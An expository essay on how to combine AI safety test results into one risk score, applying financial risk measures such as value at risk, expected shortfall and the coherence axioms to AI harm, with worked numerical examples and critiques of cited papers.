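# Which axioms an aggregate AI safety risk score should satisfy

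## From many test results to one number

An aggregate AI safety risk score is a single number or grade that summarises how an AI system behaved on many safety tests. Developers publish these scores in the documents that accompany a new model, and outside evaluators use them to compare models. A score saves readers from going through hundreds of separate results, but it discards most of the information in them. Two evaluators who start from the same results can reach different scores, and even rank the models differently, because they made different choices about how to combine the results.

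Banks faced a similar problem much earlier. A bank holds many positions, any of which may lose money, and wants one figure for how bad the total loss could be. A risk measure is a rule that turns the distribution of a loss into one number. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, trace the practice from Cramér's work on ruin theory in 1930, through Markowitz's portfolio theory in 1952, to the measures that banks use today. They then ask which properties a good measure should have. Theorists state such properties as axioms, and the same question arises for a safety score. Below, "loss" means the harm from one use, or one period of use, of an AI system. It is a random quantity, and larger values are worse.

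### What a safety test yields

In a safety test, an evaluator gives the system a prompt or a task, and a grader, often another language model, marks the response. The simplest mark is pass or violation, and the simplest score is the share of violations. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that 72 models given harmful instructions for a care robot had an average violation rate of 54.4%, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. Some developers instead publish the share of harmless responses, so a higher score is safer. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives harmless response rates of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for its predecessor. The harmless response rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points, while the violation rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

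In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests) and found that 166 of them, or 79%, use the proportion of failures as their main or only metric. This metric counts an insulting reply and a usable recipe for a weapon as one failure each. Some evaluators therefore grade severity. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), for example, uses a five-point scale that runs from a clear refusal to full compliance with a harmful request. This scale measures how far the model complied, which is not quite the same as how much harm would follow.

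Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce hundreds of harmless answers and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of harm for a single prompt by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results to match the original. The loss is therefore random because neither the prompt nor the model's answer is known in advance.

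### The choices behind a score

An evaluator needs a severity scale before combining marks into a score. For *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that act in the physical world, two language models rated each hazard from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings and divided the averages into four degrees (low, moderate, high, severe), with cutoffs at 1, 4, 7 and 8.5. The two models ordered the hazards almost identically, and human judges agreed with the ordering in 93.3% of a sample of 30 pairs. These results support the order of the four degrees but not any particular distance between them. Averaging grades from 1 to 4 therefore adds an assumption, that the step from low to moderate is as large as the step from high to severe. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and that 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

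The scale also includes finer judgements. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) somewhat lowers the severity of a harmful answer if the model added a legal or ethical disclaimer. The formula therefore assumes that a disclaimer makes harmful advice less harmful, which is an empirical claim.

An aggregate score also depends on how much weight each situation gets. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reports unsafe rates separately for base prompts and attack prompts. On privacy violations, the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 19.2% of base prompts and 85.5% of attack prompts, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 22.0% and 62.3%. The small model has the lower average unsafe rate if attacks make up less than about 11% of the mix, and the larger model does above that share. Most test sets contain whatever share of attacks their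 makers happened to collect, and that share acts as a weight even if nobody chose it as one. Developers who report settings separately avoid choosing weights, but leave that choice to the reader. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Whether a single score would have changed much depends on the weights given to those two settings.

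Kinds of harm also need weights. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scores each model by its percentage of safe responses across ten domains. The six best models all averaged above 83%, yet none of them gave safe responses to more than half of the prompts on privacy and impersonation. An evaluator can also use the worst result instead of an average. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) grades each response from 0 to 3 in four categories of harm and keeps the highest (most harmful) grade, so good behaviour in one category cannot make up for bad behaviour in another.

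These choices give every possible outcome a loss and a weight, which together form a distribution. The remaining choice is the risk measure.

### Ranking systems and estimating harm

People use scores to rank systems and to estimate harm. A ranking score compares systems on one fixed test. Its weights may be artificial, as long as they are the same for every system, and its conclusion holds for that test. An estimating score estimates how much harm a system will do in use. When safety engineers talk about "risk", they usually mean something like this second kind of score. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

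An estimate needs something that no test set contains, which is a model of exposure: the amount of use during which incidents could occur, and how that use divides among situations. For a period of use, the expected harm is

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_s n_s \, p_s \, c_s$$

where $n_s$ is the number of uses in situation $s$, $p_s$ is the chance of a failure there, and $c_s$ is the average harm when a failure happens. A good test can supply $p_s$. The count $n_s$ has to come from data or assumptions about users, and $c_s$ from knowledge of consequences.

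Yu and colleagues show how much $n_s$ matters. They took published refusal rates for harmful requests and multiplied each model's failure rate in a category by how common that category is in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, failed to refuse 31.2% of requests for sexual content and 17.2% of those about violence and extremism, a ratio of less than two. Sexual content is much more common among real requests, so the weighting raises the ratio to nearly fourteen. The weighting can also change how models rank when categories are combined. Yu and colleagues remark that it preserves the ranking, but this is guaranteed only within a single category. On a plain average over their four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests and Llama 3 8B refused 83%. Adding up the weighted failures gives about 20 per thousand queries for Opus and 14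 for Llama, which puts Llama ahead.

Their second example carries the calculation through to money. It estimates what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users:

- a failure rate on copyright tests of about 1 in 100, when the prompt is a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's safeguards);
- jailbreaks in about 1 in 100 real conversations;
- about 1 in 1,000 alleged infringements reaching court;
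- about 3 million queries a year;
- a typical award of about 32,000 US dollars.

The product is on the order of 10,000 dollars a year, and only the first factor comes from a safety test. Yu and colleagues offer the figure to illustrate the method, and they use typical severity as the last factor. But an expected loss requires the ordinary average of the awards, which a few very large awards pull up. If the awards followed a lognormal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the average would be about fourteen times the typical award, and the estimate would increase in the same proportion.

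A score that looks like a probability of harm may be useful only for ranking models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another language model's vocabulary. Using the same distribution for every model makes the results comparable, but the paper states that they are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

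Developers often use the same pre-release tests to stress-test a model in rare situations and to find out how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, separates these two purposes. Prompts that evaluators picked because they provoke failures are suited to stress-testing but reveal little about how often a model fails in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, Williams and colleagues have the new model respond in real conversations from an earlier model's users, so the test includes a sample of exposure. Their forecasts hold only for traffic like that sample. The simulation can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

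### Five measures

Let $L$ be the loss. The mean, $E[L]$, weights each possible loss by its probability. The maximum is the smallest number that $L$ is certain not to exceed.

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile. At level $\alpha$ it is the smallest level that the loss stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf\{\ell : P(L \le \ell) \ge \alpha\}$$

Expected shortfall (ES), which many authors call conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share $1-\alpha$ of cases. Emmer and colleagues write it as an average of quantiles:

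$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) contrasts the two measures by the questions they are used to answer. At the 95% level, VaR is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases, and ES is the average loss in those cases.

The expectile is a generalised mean that weights losses above it more heavily than losses below it. At level $\tau$ it is the number $e$ that solves

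$$\tau\,E[\max(L-e,0)] = (1-\tau)\,E[\max(e-L,0)]$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ the two sides have equal weight, so $e$ is the mean. At $\tau = 0.95$ a value above $e$ counts nineteen times as much as one equally far below it, which raises $e$.

### Two models with the same mean

Suppose model A causes a loss of 1 in 10% of conversations, and model B causes a loss of 100 in 0.1% of them. All other conversations are harmless. Both models have a mean loss of 0.1 per conversation.

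For model A, only 90% of conversations have no loss, which is less than 95%, so VaR at 95% is 1. For model B, 99.9% have no loss, so VaR is 0. The worst 5% of model A's conversations all have a loss of 1, so ES is 1. Among the worst 5% of model B's conversations, one in fifty has a loss of 100 and the rest have none, so ES is 2. The expectile of A solves $0.95 \times 0.1 \times (1-e) = 0.05 \times 0.9 \times e$, which gives about 0.68. For B the equation is $0.95 \times 0.001 \times (100-e) = 0.05 \times 0.999 \times e$, which gives about 1.87.

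| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | neither |
| VaR at 95% | 1 | 0 | B |
| ES at 95% | 1 | 2 | A |
| Expectile at 95% | 0.68 | 1.87 | A |
| Maximum | 1 | 100 | A |

Real results can show the same pattern, though less dramatically. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher ES at 95% (3.782 against 3.499). The differences are small, and Abhishek and colleagues caution that some neighbouring models on their list are statistically indistinguishable.

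The definition of ES needs care when many outcomes tie, as they do in safety tests with many harmless results. A common shortcut takes the average of all losses at or above VaR. For model B, VaR is 0 and every conversation has a loss of at least 0, so the shortcut averages all of them and gives the plain mean of 0.1. Averaging only the losses above VaR gives 100. The quantile formula gives 2, the true average of the worst 5%.

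The level matters as much as the measure. At 90%, the two models tie on both VaR (0) and ES (1). At 99%, ES is 1 for A and 10 for B, while VaR still favours B, as it does up to the 99.9% level. The severity scale, which is applied before any risk measure, can also change which model looks safer. If a grader using a 0 to 4 scale gives A's failures a 1 and B's a 4, the means become 0.1 and 0.004, ES at 95% becomes 1 and 0.08, and B looks safer on both.

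The comparison also depends on the unit of exposure. Over 10,000 conversations, both models have an expected total loss of 1,000. If failures occur independently, the 95% VaR of that total is about 1,050 for A and 1,500 for B. VaR did not reflect B's failures in a single conversation, but it does over 10,000 because some failures are then almost certain to occur.

### What an axiom does

Arithmetic alone doesn't settle which row of the table to publish. Axioms narrow the choice by excluding measures that behave unacceptably. Under monotonicity, for example, if one system's loss is at least as large as another's in every outcome, its score must not be lower. Accepting this axiom rules out variance, which finance used as its main risk measure for decades. A system that causes a loss of 1 in every conversation has a variance of 0 because its loss never varies, while model A, which is harmless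 nine times out of ten, has a variance of 0.09.

The axioms a score needs depend on its purpose. Doubling every score doesn't change a ranking, but it makes an estimate of harm wrong by a factor of two. Requirements that fix the scale therefore matter for estimates but hardly at all for rankings.

Individually attractive axioms can also conflict, in which case no measure satisfies them all. In the comparison by Emmer and colleagues, value at risk (VaR) is elicitable, which means that some penalty for wrong forecasts is lowest on average only when the forecast is the true value. But VaR is not coherent, because it does not satisfy all of a standard set of four axioms that includes monotonicity. Expected shortfall (ES) is coherent but not elicitable. Expectiles at levels of one half and above are both, but they can give credit for diversification when losses always rise and fall together and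 so offer none.

Emmer and colleagues also report a conflict between subadditivity (the risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks) and robustness (one additional observation should not move the estimate much). For example, in a test of 1,000 conversations with Model B, a single failure moves the estimate of ES at 95% from 0 to 2, and a second moves it to 4, while VaR stays at 0. Emmer and colleagues give this kind of robustness little weight in finance and insurance, where very large losses are real events and firms record them carefully. A safety evaluator who sees one severe failure in 1,000 conversations has less certain evidence, because the failure could be the event that matters most or a mistake by the grader.

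## Theory: the coherence axioms applied to harm

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed the four axioms that define a coherent risk measure, with financial regulation in mind. In their account, which Emmer and colleagues quote, the risk of an unacceptable position is the smallest amount of extra capital, prudently invested, that would make a regulator accept it. The axioms follow fairly naturally from this definition because capital and losses are both sums of money. A safety score is not usually an amount of capital, so applying the axioms to it requires a different justification.

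### What the axioms mean for harm

For losses $L$, $L_1$ and $L_2$, a fixed amount $a$ and a factor $h \ge 0$, the axioms are:

- monotonicity: if $L_1 \le L_2$ in every outcome, then $\rho(L_1) \le \rho(L_2)$;
- translation invariance: $\rho(L + a) = \rho(L) + a$;
- positive homogeneity: $\rho(hL) = h\,\rho(L)$;
- subadditivity: $\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2)$.

Monotonicity rules out variance, but also formulas that look more reasonable, such as the mean loss plus two standard deviations. Under this formula, a system that causes a loss of 1 in every conversation scores 1, since its standard deviation is 0. A system that causes the same loss in 90% of conversations and none in the rest has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so it scores 1.5. The second system is never worse and sometimes better, but its score is higher. The formula satisfies the other three axioms,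 so those axioms do not guarantee monotonicity.

Translation invariance and positive homogeneity keep the score in the same units as the harm. If every use of an agent exposes one more customer record, the score should rise by the harm of one record. If every failure exposes twice as many records, the score should double. Together the two axioms imply that a system that always causes a loss of 5 scores 5. They make sense only if differences and ratios between losses are meaningful, which is not true of a severity scale that only ranks harms.

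Positive homogeneity concerns scaling the size of each loss, though it is easy to misread as a claim about the number of users. Doubling the number of conversations adds new losses instead of doubling each existing one. The new losses may or may not occur at the same time as the old ones, and the axiom does not cover that case.

Suppose one team tests a system for privacy failures and another tests it for dangerous advice. If they use a subadditive measure, the sum of their scores is an upper bound on the score for the total loss. This holds however the two kinds of failure are related, which is useful because testers can rarely infer this relationship from their results.

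Ranking systems requires much less than the full set of axioms. If no score is negative, squaring every score keeps the systems in the same order, even though it breaks every axiom except monotonicity.

### Two failure channels

Suppose a system can fail in two ways, each causing a loss of 100 with probability 4%. The failures may be independent or always happen together.

| | One channel | Both, independent | Both, always together |
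|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| VaR at 95% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| ES at 95% | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

Each channel alone is harmless 96% of the time, so its VaR at 95% is 0. When the channels are independent, the chance that neither fails is $0.96^2$, or 92.16%. That is less than 95%, so the VaR of the total is 100, even though two teams assessing the channels separately could each report 0. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) gives a general way to construct such cases, using two events that each fall below the probability threshold but whose combined probability exceeds it. A developer could therefore reduce the reported VaR from 100 to 0 in each category by splitting one failure that occurs 8% of the time into two categories of 4% each.

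For ES, the worst 5% of cases for one channel consist of the 4% with a loss of 100 and another 1% with no loss, which gives an average of 80. With independent channels, both fail in 0.16% of cases, and the remaining 4.84% of the worst 5% have a loss of 100:

$$\mathrm{ES}_{0.95} = \frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2$$

This is well below the ceiling of 160 because the two failures rarely coincide. The difference is the credit for diversification.

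If the channels always fail together, ES reaches the ceiling and there is no credit. VaR falls from 100 to 0, even though a loss of 200 is now 25 times as likely.

Föllmer and Weber note that VaR is subadditive for normally distributed losses at the usual levels, as it is for a broader family of symmetric distributions. But safety losses tend to be zero in almost all cases and large in a few, which is nothing like a normal distribution.

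### A coherent measure is a worst case over scenarios

Every coherent measure, under mild technical conditions, has the form

$$\rho(L) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[L]$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of probability models and $E_Q[L]$ is the expected loss if model $Q$ is true. The supremum is, in effect, the largest of these expected losses. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, trace the result to Huber, who proved it in 1981 for finitely many outcomes and in a different context. Artzner and colleagues call the models "generalised scenarios".

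The worst-case expected loss over a set of models satisfies all four axioms. It is subadditive because the same model must apply to both losses when they are added, whereas each loss on its own can be evaluated under the model that is worst for it. The other three axioms hold because they hold for the expected loss under each model. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that any measure satisfying the four axioms equals the worst-case expected loss over some set of models, even if it was not defined that way.

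ES at 95% is coherent if mean losses are finite. It corresponds to the set of all models that multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 20. In the example, the worst such model for one channel raises its failure rate from 4% to 80%, which gives an expected loss of 80. For the two independent channels, the worst model raises the chance of a double failure from 0.16% to 3.2% and puts all the remaining probability on single failures, which again gives an expected loss of 103.2.

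For an AI system, each model in the theory can be a test scenario, meaning a particular mix of users, requests and attacks. The highest mean loss across several such mixes is a coherent score. To compute it, an evaluator needs only a range for the share of attacks, whereas a plain average needs an exact share. The privacy results in *Beyond Binary Labels* rank Llama 3.1 8B ahead of Llama 3.3 70B when attacks are rare and behind it when they are common. If attacks could make up 0 to 5% of prompts, the highest unsafe rates are about 22.5% for the small model and 24.0% for the large one. Extending the range to 50% reverses the order, with rates of about 52% and 42%.

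The set can also represent an adversary who picks whichever scenario does the most harm. The adversary may pick a different scenario for each system, so the score can account for attackers who adapt to a system's weak points. But the evaluator has to fix the list of scenarios in advance and use the same list for every loss, so an attack missing from the list has no effect on the score.

The axioms don't determine which scenarios (probability models) to include. The score is the mean harm if the set contains a single model and the maximum harm if it contains every possible model. Both scores are coherent, as are many between them. Two evaluators can therefore accept all four axioms and still disagree about which of two systems is safer.

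### Convex risk measures

Some theorists consider coherence too strict. Föllmer and Weber object to positive homogeneity. They treat a position as acceptable if its risk is zero or less, so homogeneity makes any multiple of an acceptable position acceptable too, however large. They find this questionable because very large positions bring additional problems. For example, a bank that sells a huge holding quickly will drive down the price.

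The objection is weaker for safety scores. Harm is never negative, so a regulator who wants to permit any risky system has to set a tolerance above zero. Under homogeneity, doubling every loss doubles the score, so a large enough multiple of the losses will always exceed the tolerance.

Föllmer and Schied, Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, and Heath independently proposed a weaker requirement in the early 2000s. A convex risk measure satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance, but in place of the other two axioms it satisfies

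$$\rho(\lambda L_1 + (1-\lambda) L_2) \le \lambda\,\rho(L_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\rho(L_2)$$

for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If harm is proportional to the amount of work a system does, the left side is the risk of giving a share $\lambda$ of the work to one system and the rest to another. Dividing the work in this way should be no riskier than the weighted average of the two separate risks.

A convex measure is also a worst case over models, but with a penalty $\alpha(Q)$ for each:

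$$\rho(L) = \sup_{Q} \{E_Q[L] - \alpha(Q)\}$$

Föllmer and Weber describe the models as stress tests, and the penalty as setting how seriously to take each one. In a coherent measure the penalty is either zero or infinite, so each stress test counts fully or not at all. A convex measure also allows a stress test to count partially.

For example, suppose a system has an expected loss of 1 in ordinary use, with no penalty, and 5 under a coordinated attack, with a penalty of 6. Ordinary use contributes 1 and the attack contributes $5 - 6 = -1$, so the score is 1. If every loss doubles, ordinary use contributes 2 and the attack contributes $10 - 6 = 4$, so the score is 4. Doubling the loss has quadrupled the score, which violates positive homogeneity. It also violates subadditivity, because two copies of the same loss have a combined risk of 4, while their separate risks sum to 2.

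### Harm without capital

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both of the US Federal Reserve, examine each axiom for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to move money, edit records or run code. They start from the way banks manage the risk of relying on models, and conclude that much of that framework carries over to agents but that capital does not.

They give three reasons. First, capital and financial losses share a unit, whereas a single agent session might leak passwords, misdirect a payment and break a regulation, and no exchange rate between those harms is defensible. Second, capital is interchangeable, so a dollar offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. Safeguards such as human review, rollback and permission limits are not interchangeable. Review stops a fraction of harmful actions, rollback reduces the damage from others, and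 spare review capacity cannot restore a deleted database. Third, capital can cover a monetary loss after the event, but nobody can take back leaked data.

The argument from irreversibility proves less than Nagaraj and Lee suggest, because companies can hold capital against irreversible harms. Life insurers hold capital against deaths, and a developer could hold it against its legal liability for leaked data. In both cases the capital covers what the company owes but does not reduce the harm to the people who died or whose data leaked. Since a safety score is usually meant to describe that harm, the conclusion that the score is not an amount of capital still stands.

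Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single number with the set of all safeguard configurations that would make a deployment acceptable, and check whether this set satisfies the four axioms.

#### Monotonicity

In their account, monotonicity holds because more harm leaves fewer configurations that are good enough. This is right for harm that remains after safeguards have acted, but it can fail for harm that an agent attempts. Suppose reviewers always notice and block a transfer of $100,000 but overlook one of $1,000. An agent that attempts the larger transfer then does less damage than one that attempts the smaller. An evaluator who tests models without safeguards therefore cannot assume that they will rank the same once safeguards are in place.

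#### Translation invariance

Nagaraj and Lee reject translation invariance because a unit of safeguard does not remove a fixed unit of harm. The premise is correct, as expected shortfall (ES) shows. If each failure causes a loss of 100, a safeguard that stops half of all failures reduces ES at 95% from 80 to 40 in a system that fails 4% of the time. In a system that fails 20% of the time, the same safeguard reduces the failure rate to 10% but leaves ES at 100, because the worst 5% of outcomes are still all failures. A second such safeguard also leaves ES at 100, and a third reduces it to 50.

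But ES satisfies translation invariance throughout this example. The axiom specifies how the score changes when a fixed amount is added to the loss. It does not imply that any safeguard can subtract a fixed amount. Nagaraj and Lee have shown that safeguards do not act on losses the way cash does. This removes the axiom's original justification, but it gives no reason to give up the axiom for the harm that remains. The axiom's remaining purpose is to keep the score in units of harm.

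Nagaraj and Lee's replacement axiom, containment-subadditivity, is also less clear than the one it imitates. El Karoui and Ravanelli weakened translation invariance for cases in which the value of future money is uncertain, so that a unit of cash reduces the risk by at most one unit. Nagaraj and Lee support their version with a simulation in which each extra unit of review reduces the risk by less than the one before, but diminishing returns are a different property from a one-unit limit. The limit has no meaning unless safeguards and harm are measured in the same unit, and Nagaraj and Lee deny that they are. Returns also do not always diminish, since in the 20% example the third safeguard achieves more than the first two.

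#### Positive homogeneity

Nagaraj and Lee drop positive homogeneity because risk can grow faster than the size of a deployment. For example, human reviewers may keep up with 100 flagged actions a day but fall behind at 200. This danger is real, but it again concerns the loss, not the measure. When reviewers fall behind, doubling the deployment more than doubles the loss, and a homogeneous measure such as ES will reflect the increase. Nagaraj and Lee also mention that different agents may have access to some of the same systems. This overlap could make risk grow faster or slower than the deployment, since a second agent that leaks the same records as the first exposes nothing new.

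There is a logical difficulty as well. Nagaraj and Lee describe their measure as convex but not homogeneous, and in the same list they rely on subadditivity. Föllmer and Weber point out that any two of convexity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third. The proof is short for a score that gives zero to a harmless system. Convexity implies that

$$\rho(L) = \rho\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 2L + \tfrac12 \cdot 0\right) \le \tfrac12\,\rho(2L)$$

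so doubling a loss at least doubles its score. Subadditivity implies that $\rho(L + L) \le 2\rho(L)$, so doubling a loss at most doubles its score. The score must therefore exactly double, and a similar argument covers other multiples. Föllmer and Weber state the result for measures that are also translation invariant, but this argument never uses that axiom, so giving it up does not help. Anyone who wants to keep convexity and drop homogeneity has to drop subadditivity too.

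Nagaraj and Lee avoid the problem in practice. For the theorems about safeguards, they apply ES to the remaining harm, one kind at a time, and take the worst case over a finite list of attack models. The maximum of several coherent measures is coherent, so this calculation satisfies all four axioms for each kind of harm.

Attackers are a better reason to abandon homogeneity than overworked reviewers. Nagaraj and Lee propose interpreting the penalty $\alpha(Q)$ as the cost to an attacker of bringing about scenario $Q$, rather than as a measure of implausibility, as in finance. The worst scenario is then the one that gives the attacker the most harm net of cost, which need not be the most extreme. In the example above, an attack that costs 6 is not worthwhile when it does 5 units of harm, but it becomes worthwhile when the harm doubles to 10. A larger deployment can therefore attract attacks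 that a smaller one would not, and in that case both homogeneity and subadditivity fail.

However, once the attack is worthwhile, the convex measure gives a score of 4, while the victims suffer an expected loss of 10. Subtracting the attacker's costs helps predict which attack will happen, but it should not be part of an estimate of the harm. It also requires attack costs and harm to be in the same units. Nagaraj and Lee's alternative of considering every attack up to a given budget avoids both problems, and the worst expected loss over that fixed set is coherent.

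#### Subadditivity

Nagaraj and Lee argue that a coherent measure gives no credit for diversification when failures are comonotone, meaning that they always rise and fall together. They apply this to a fleet of agents built on one model, where a single flaw could affect every agent at once.

The mathematical claim holds for ES but not for expectiles, which are also coherent at this level. Suppose one channel causes a loss of 100 in 4% of cases, and another causes a loss of 100 in 10% of cases, including every case in which the first one fails. At the 95% level, ES is 80 and 100 for the separate channels and 180 for the total, so ES gives no credit. The expectiles are about 44 and 68, which add up to 112, but the expectile of the total is 95. An evaluator who wants to rule out this false credit needs a further axiom, comonotonic additivity, which requires the risks of comonotone losses to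 add up. In the comparison by Emmer and colleagues, ES and VaR satisfy it and expectiles do not.

The empirical claim is also too strong. Agents that share a model still receive different requests and produce partly random outputs, so their failures are correlated but not comonotone. In Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, the risk per agent in a fleet with a shared model is about a third of the risk of a single agent. With identical comonotone losses, the two would be equal. A risk score should therefore give a fleet with a shared model some credit for diversification, but less than it gives a fleet of independent agents.

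### When systems create new harm together

Subadditivity can seem wrong for AI systems that interact. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but cannot send them out, and another can post to public websites but has no confidential files. Each has a loss of 0 when tested alone. Once an operator connects them, confidential files end up online in 1% of cases, with a loss of 100. ES at 95% is 0 for each agent and 20 for the pair, which is more than the sum of the agents' separate scores.

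But the pair's loss is not the sum of the two separate losses. That sum is always 0, and so is its ES, exactly as subadditivity requires. The connection creates a third loss, $I$, and the axiom applies to all three:

$$\rho(L_1 + L_2 + I) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2) + \rho(I)$$

So the example does not break the axiom. It shows that the evaluator left out a term.

Finance has a close parallel in markets where assets are hard to sell. In these markets, the value of two portfolios held together need not equal the sum of their separate values. Acerbi and Scandolo (2008), in *Liquidity risk theory and coherent measures of risk*, distinguish a risk measure on the value of a portfolio from one on the portfolio itself. A measure can be coherent for values without being subadditive for portfolios. Scandolo, in *Liquidity and coherent risk measures*, concludes that coherent measures remain appropriate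 in such markets. He also finds that a portfolio's risk is still a convex function of its contents, so diversification still has some benefit.

No comparable result is available for AI agents. Depending on the agents, connecting two of them may create new harm, as in the example, or prevent harm because one agent checks the other's work.

Subadditivity remains falsifiable under this defence, although a critic might object that any apparent violation can be blamed on a missing interaction term. The axiom is a requirement on measures, and measures can fail it. VaR fails it in the two-channel example, where the losses add up with no interaction.

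Evaluators can treat the sum of separate scores as an upper bound on the total only if someone has also tested the systems together. A regulator who approves two agents after testing them separately has learned nothing about $I$, whichever risk measure was used.

### Can a measure be too subadditive?

Dhaene and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when losses simply add up. They consider an insurer that must hold capital of $\rho(L)$. If the loss exceeds the capital, the excess goes unpaid. When two insurers merge, a subadditive measure allows them to hold less capital in total, and they ask whether this leaves policyholders worse off.

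A merger can lower the required capital while raising the expected unpaid loss. In one example, two insurers each face a loss that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The losses are identical when they exceed 0.9 and independent otherwise. With ES at 85% as the capital requirement, each insurer holds 0.925, for a total of 1.85, and their combined expected unpaid loss is about 0.0056. After a merger, the required capital falls to 1.80 and the expected unpaid loss rises to 0.01. The requirement falls because moderately bad losses partly offset each other, but the worst losses, which exhaust the capital, always coincide.

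This does not always happen. With the two independent failure channels, separate reserves of 80 each leave an expected 1.6 uncovered in total. A joint reserve of 103.2 leaves only about 0.15, because it fully covers any single failure and double failures are rare.

Dhaene and colleagues prove that no simple fix is available. If a merger must never increase the unpaid loss in any outcome, then the capital requirement cannot fall at all whenever both insurers could exceed their capital at the same time. They suggest a compromise that they call the regulator's condition: a merger must not increase the expected unpaid loss plus the cost of holding capital,

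$$E[\max(L - \rho(L), 0)] + \varepsilon\,\rho(L)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the cost of each unit of capital. VaR at level $1 - \varepsilon$ satisfies this condition and also makes the total cost as small as possible. ES at the same level satisfies it too. In the merger example, with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the total cost falls slightly, from 0.283 to 0.280, since the saving on capital outweighs the increase in unpaid losses.

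This result does not support using VaR as a safety score, because Dhaene and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a claim about measuring risk. In their analysis, VaR is the best amount of capital to hold, and the risk is whatever that capital fails to cover. They suggest that "solvency capital requirement" would be a better term than "risk measure" for what they study. Their formulas support the distinction. When the insurer holds VaR at level $1 - \varepsilon$, the total cost that remains is exactly $\varepsilon$ times ES at that level, so ES describes how bad the position still is.

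The objection usually does not apply to a published safety score, because no reserve is held against the harm and so a lower score for a combined system cannot reduce one. It does apply if somebody uses the score to set the size of a reserve. For example, a developer might give each product an incident response team whose capacity equals the product's ES, and later combine two products under one team. With losses like those in the merger example, the joint team would be about 3% smaller than the two separate teams combined, and the expected work beyond its capacity would be almost 80% larger.

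## Theory: sensitivity to rare and severe outcomes

The mean, expected shortfall (ES) and the maximum all satisfy the four coherence axioms, but they give very different scores to a system that fails rarely but severely, because they differ in tail sensitivity. A risk measure is tail-sensitive if its value rises when the worst outcomes get worse and everything else stays the same.

### When the worst outcomes get worse

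Suppose model C combines the failures of models A and B, so that 10% of its conversations result in a loss of 1 and 0.1% result in a loss of 100. Its severe failures could become either ten times as harmful (a loss of 1,000) or ten times as frequent (1% of conversations).

| Measure | Model C | Severe failures ten times as harmful | Severe failures ten times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
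| VaR at 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ES at 95% | 2.98 | 20.98 | 20.8 |
| Half mean, half ES | 1.59 | 11.04 | 10.95 |
| Maximum | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

When severe failures become more harmful, the mean rises by 0.9 and expected shortfall (ES) by 18. ES rises twenty times as much because it averages the extra harm over the worst 5% of conversations instead of all of them. The maximum rises when the worst failure becomes more harmful, but not when it becomes more frequent. Value at risk (VaR) doesn't change in either case.

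Apart from the maximum, every measure in the table is a weighted average of quantiles,

$$\rho_w(L) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,w(u)\,du$$

or, for VaR, a limiting case with all the weight at one level. The weights $w(u)$ add up to 1. The mean weights all levels equally. ES at 95% gives no weight below the 95% level and a weight of 20 above it, and the half-and-half mixture has weights of 0.5 and 10.5. If the weight never falls as $u$ rises, so that worse outcomes never count for less, the measure is called a spectral risk measure.

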